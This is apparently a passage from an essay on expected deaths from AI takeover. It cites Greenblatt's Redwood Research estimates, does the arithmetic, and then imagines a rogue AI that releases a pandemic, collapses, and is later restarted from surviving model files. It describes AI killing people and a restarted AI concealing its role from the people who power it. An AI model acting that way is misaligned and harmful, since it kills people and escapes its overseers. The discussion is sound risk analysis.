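Ryan Greenblatt has estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about 50% of people would die in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways it could go, and that human extinction would be about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total is

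25% + 75% × 35% = 51%

Greenblatt attributes the largest part of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, to what the AIs would do after taking over, when their industry might expand until it boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. Another 4 points come from AIs that want to kill people, and about 5 from the takeover itself. He thinks keeping people alive would take so little of the AIs' resources that even a slight wish to do so would probably be enough. He considers such a wish about 85% likely, while a commenter put it at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt calls the notes containing his estimates "pretty low-effort".

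Failed attempts to take over could also kill many people, he adds. A weaker AI might need to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would find it harder to win while those people were alive. Many rogue AIs would make a pandemic more likely, since there would be a greater chance that at least one stood to gain from mass deaths. Some AIs might prefer to keep people alive as allies for a while, but that wouldn't stop the others.

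His 50% and 25% estimates don't apply to an AI that releases a pathogen and then loses its computers. They are conditional on AIs ending up with effectively all power, and they count any extinction the takeover causes within 300 years. An AI that had collapsed would never build the industry responsible for most of that risk, but it couldn't protect anyone either. The estimates also include takeovers in which hardly anybody dies, whereas here the pandemic has already happened.

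If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *x* is the chance of extinction after one that fails, the overall chance that an attempt leads to extinction is

*s* × 25% + (1 − *s*) × *x*

Redwood Research gives no figure for *x*. If Rodriguez is right, *x* is small unless the disease itself leaves fewer than about 80,000 people.

### Could somebody restart the AI?

The AI might be recoverable after it stopped running, because the model file would stay readable for as long as the storage lasted. The industry standard for server flash drives requires a drive that has used up its rated number of writes to hold data for only three months without power at 40°C, but a lightly used drive in a cool room should hold it for years. Hard disks can often hold data for a decade or more, and manufacturers rate magnetic tape for up to about 30 years. Flooding or freezing in an abandoned building would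 shorten all of these times.

Having many copies would help. If there were 100 and each independently had a 5% chance of being readable after 20 years, the chance that at least one survived would be

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

These numbers are invented. Even a readable file might be useless, because developers can encrypt their most valuable models and the people who held the keys might be dead.

What would happen next is conjecture. In the lost-crews version, technicians might restart the AI within weeks by bringing a data center back into service. After a mass-death pandemic, somebody would need the file, the software to run it, a working server and about 150 solar panels to power it. A town that still had an engineer might manage this, and might want the AI's advice enough to try. Scattered farmers probably couldn't, and by the time their descendants had rebuilt an electrical industry, the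 drives and tapes would almost certainly be unreadable.

The restarted AI would probably have the same aims as before, because training stores those in the file. It might have no record of the pandemic if its notes and logs were on other machines. It would also depend on a few people for its electricity, and they might not know that it had caused the pandemic.
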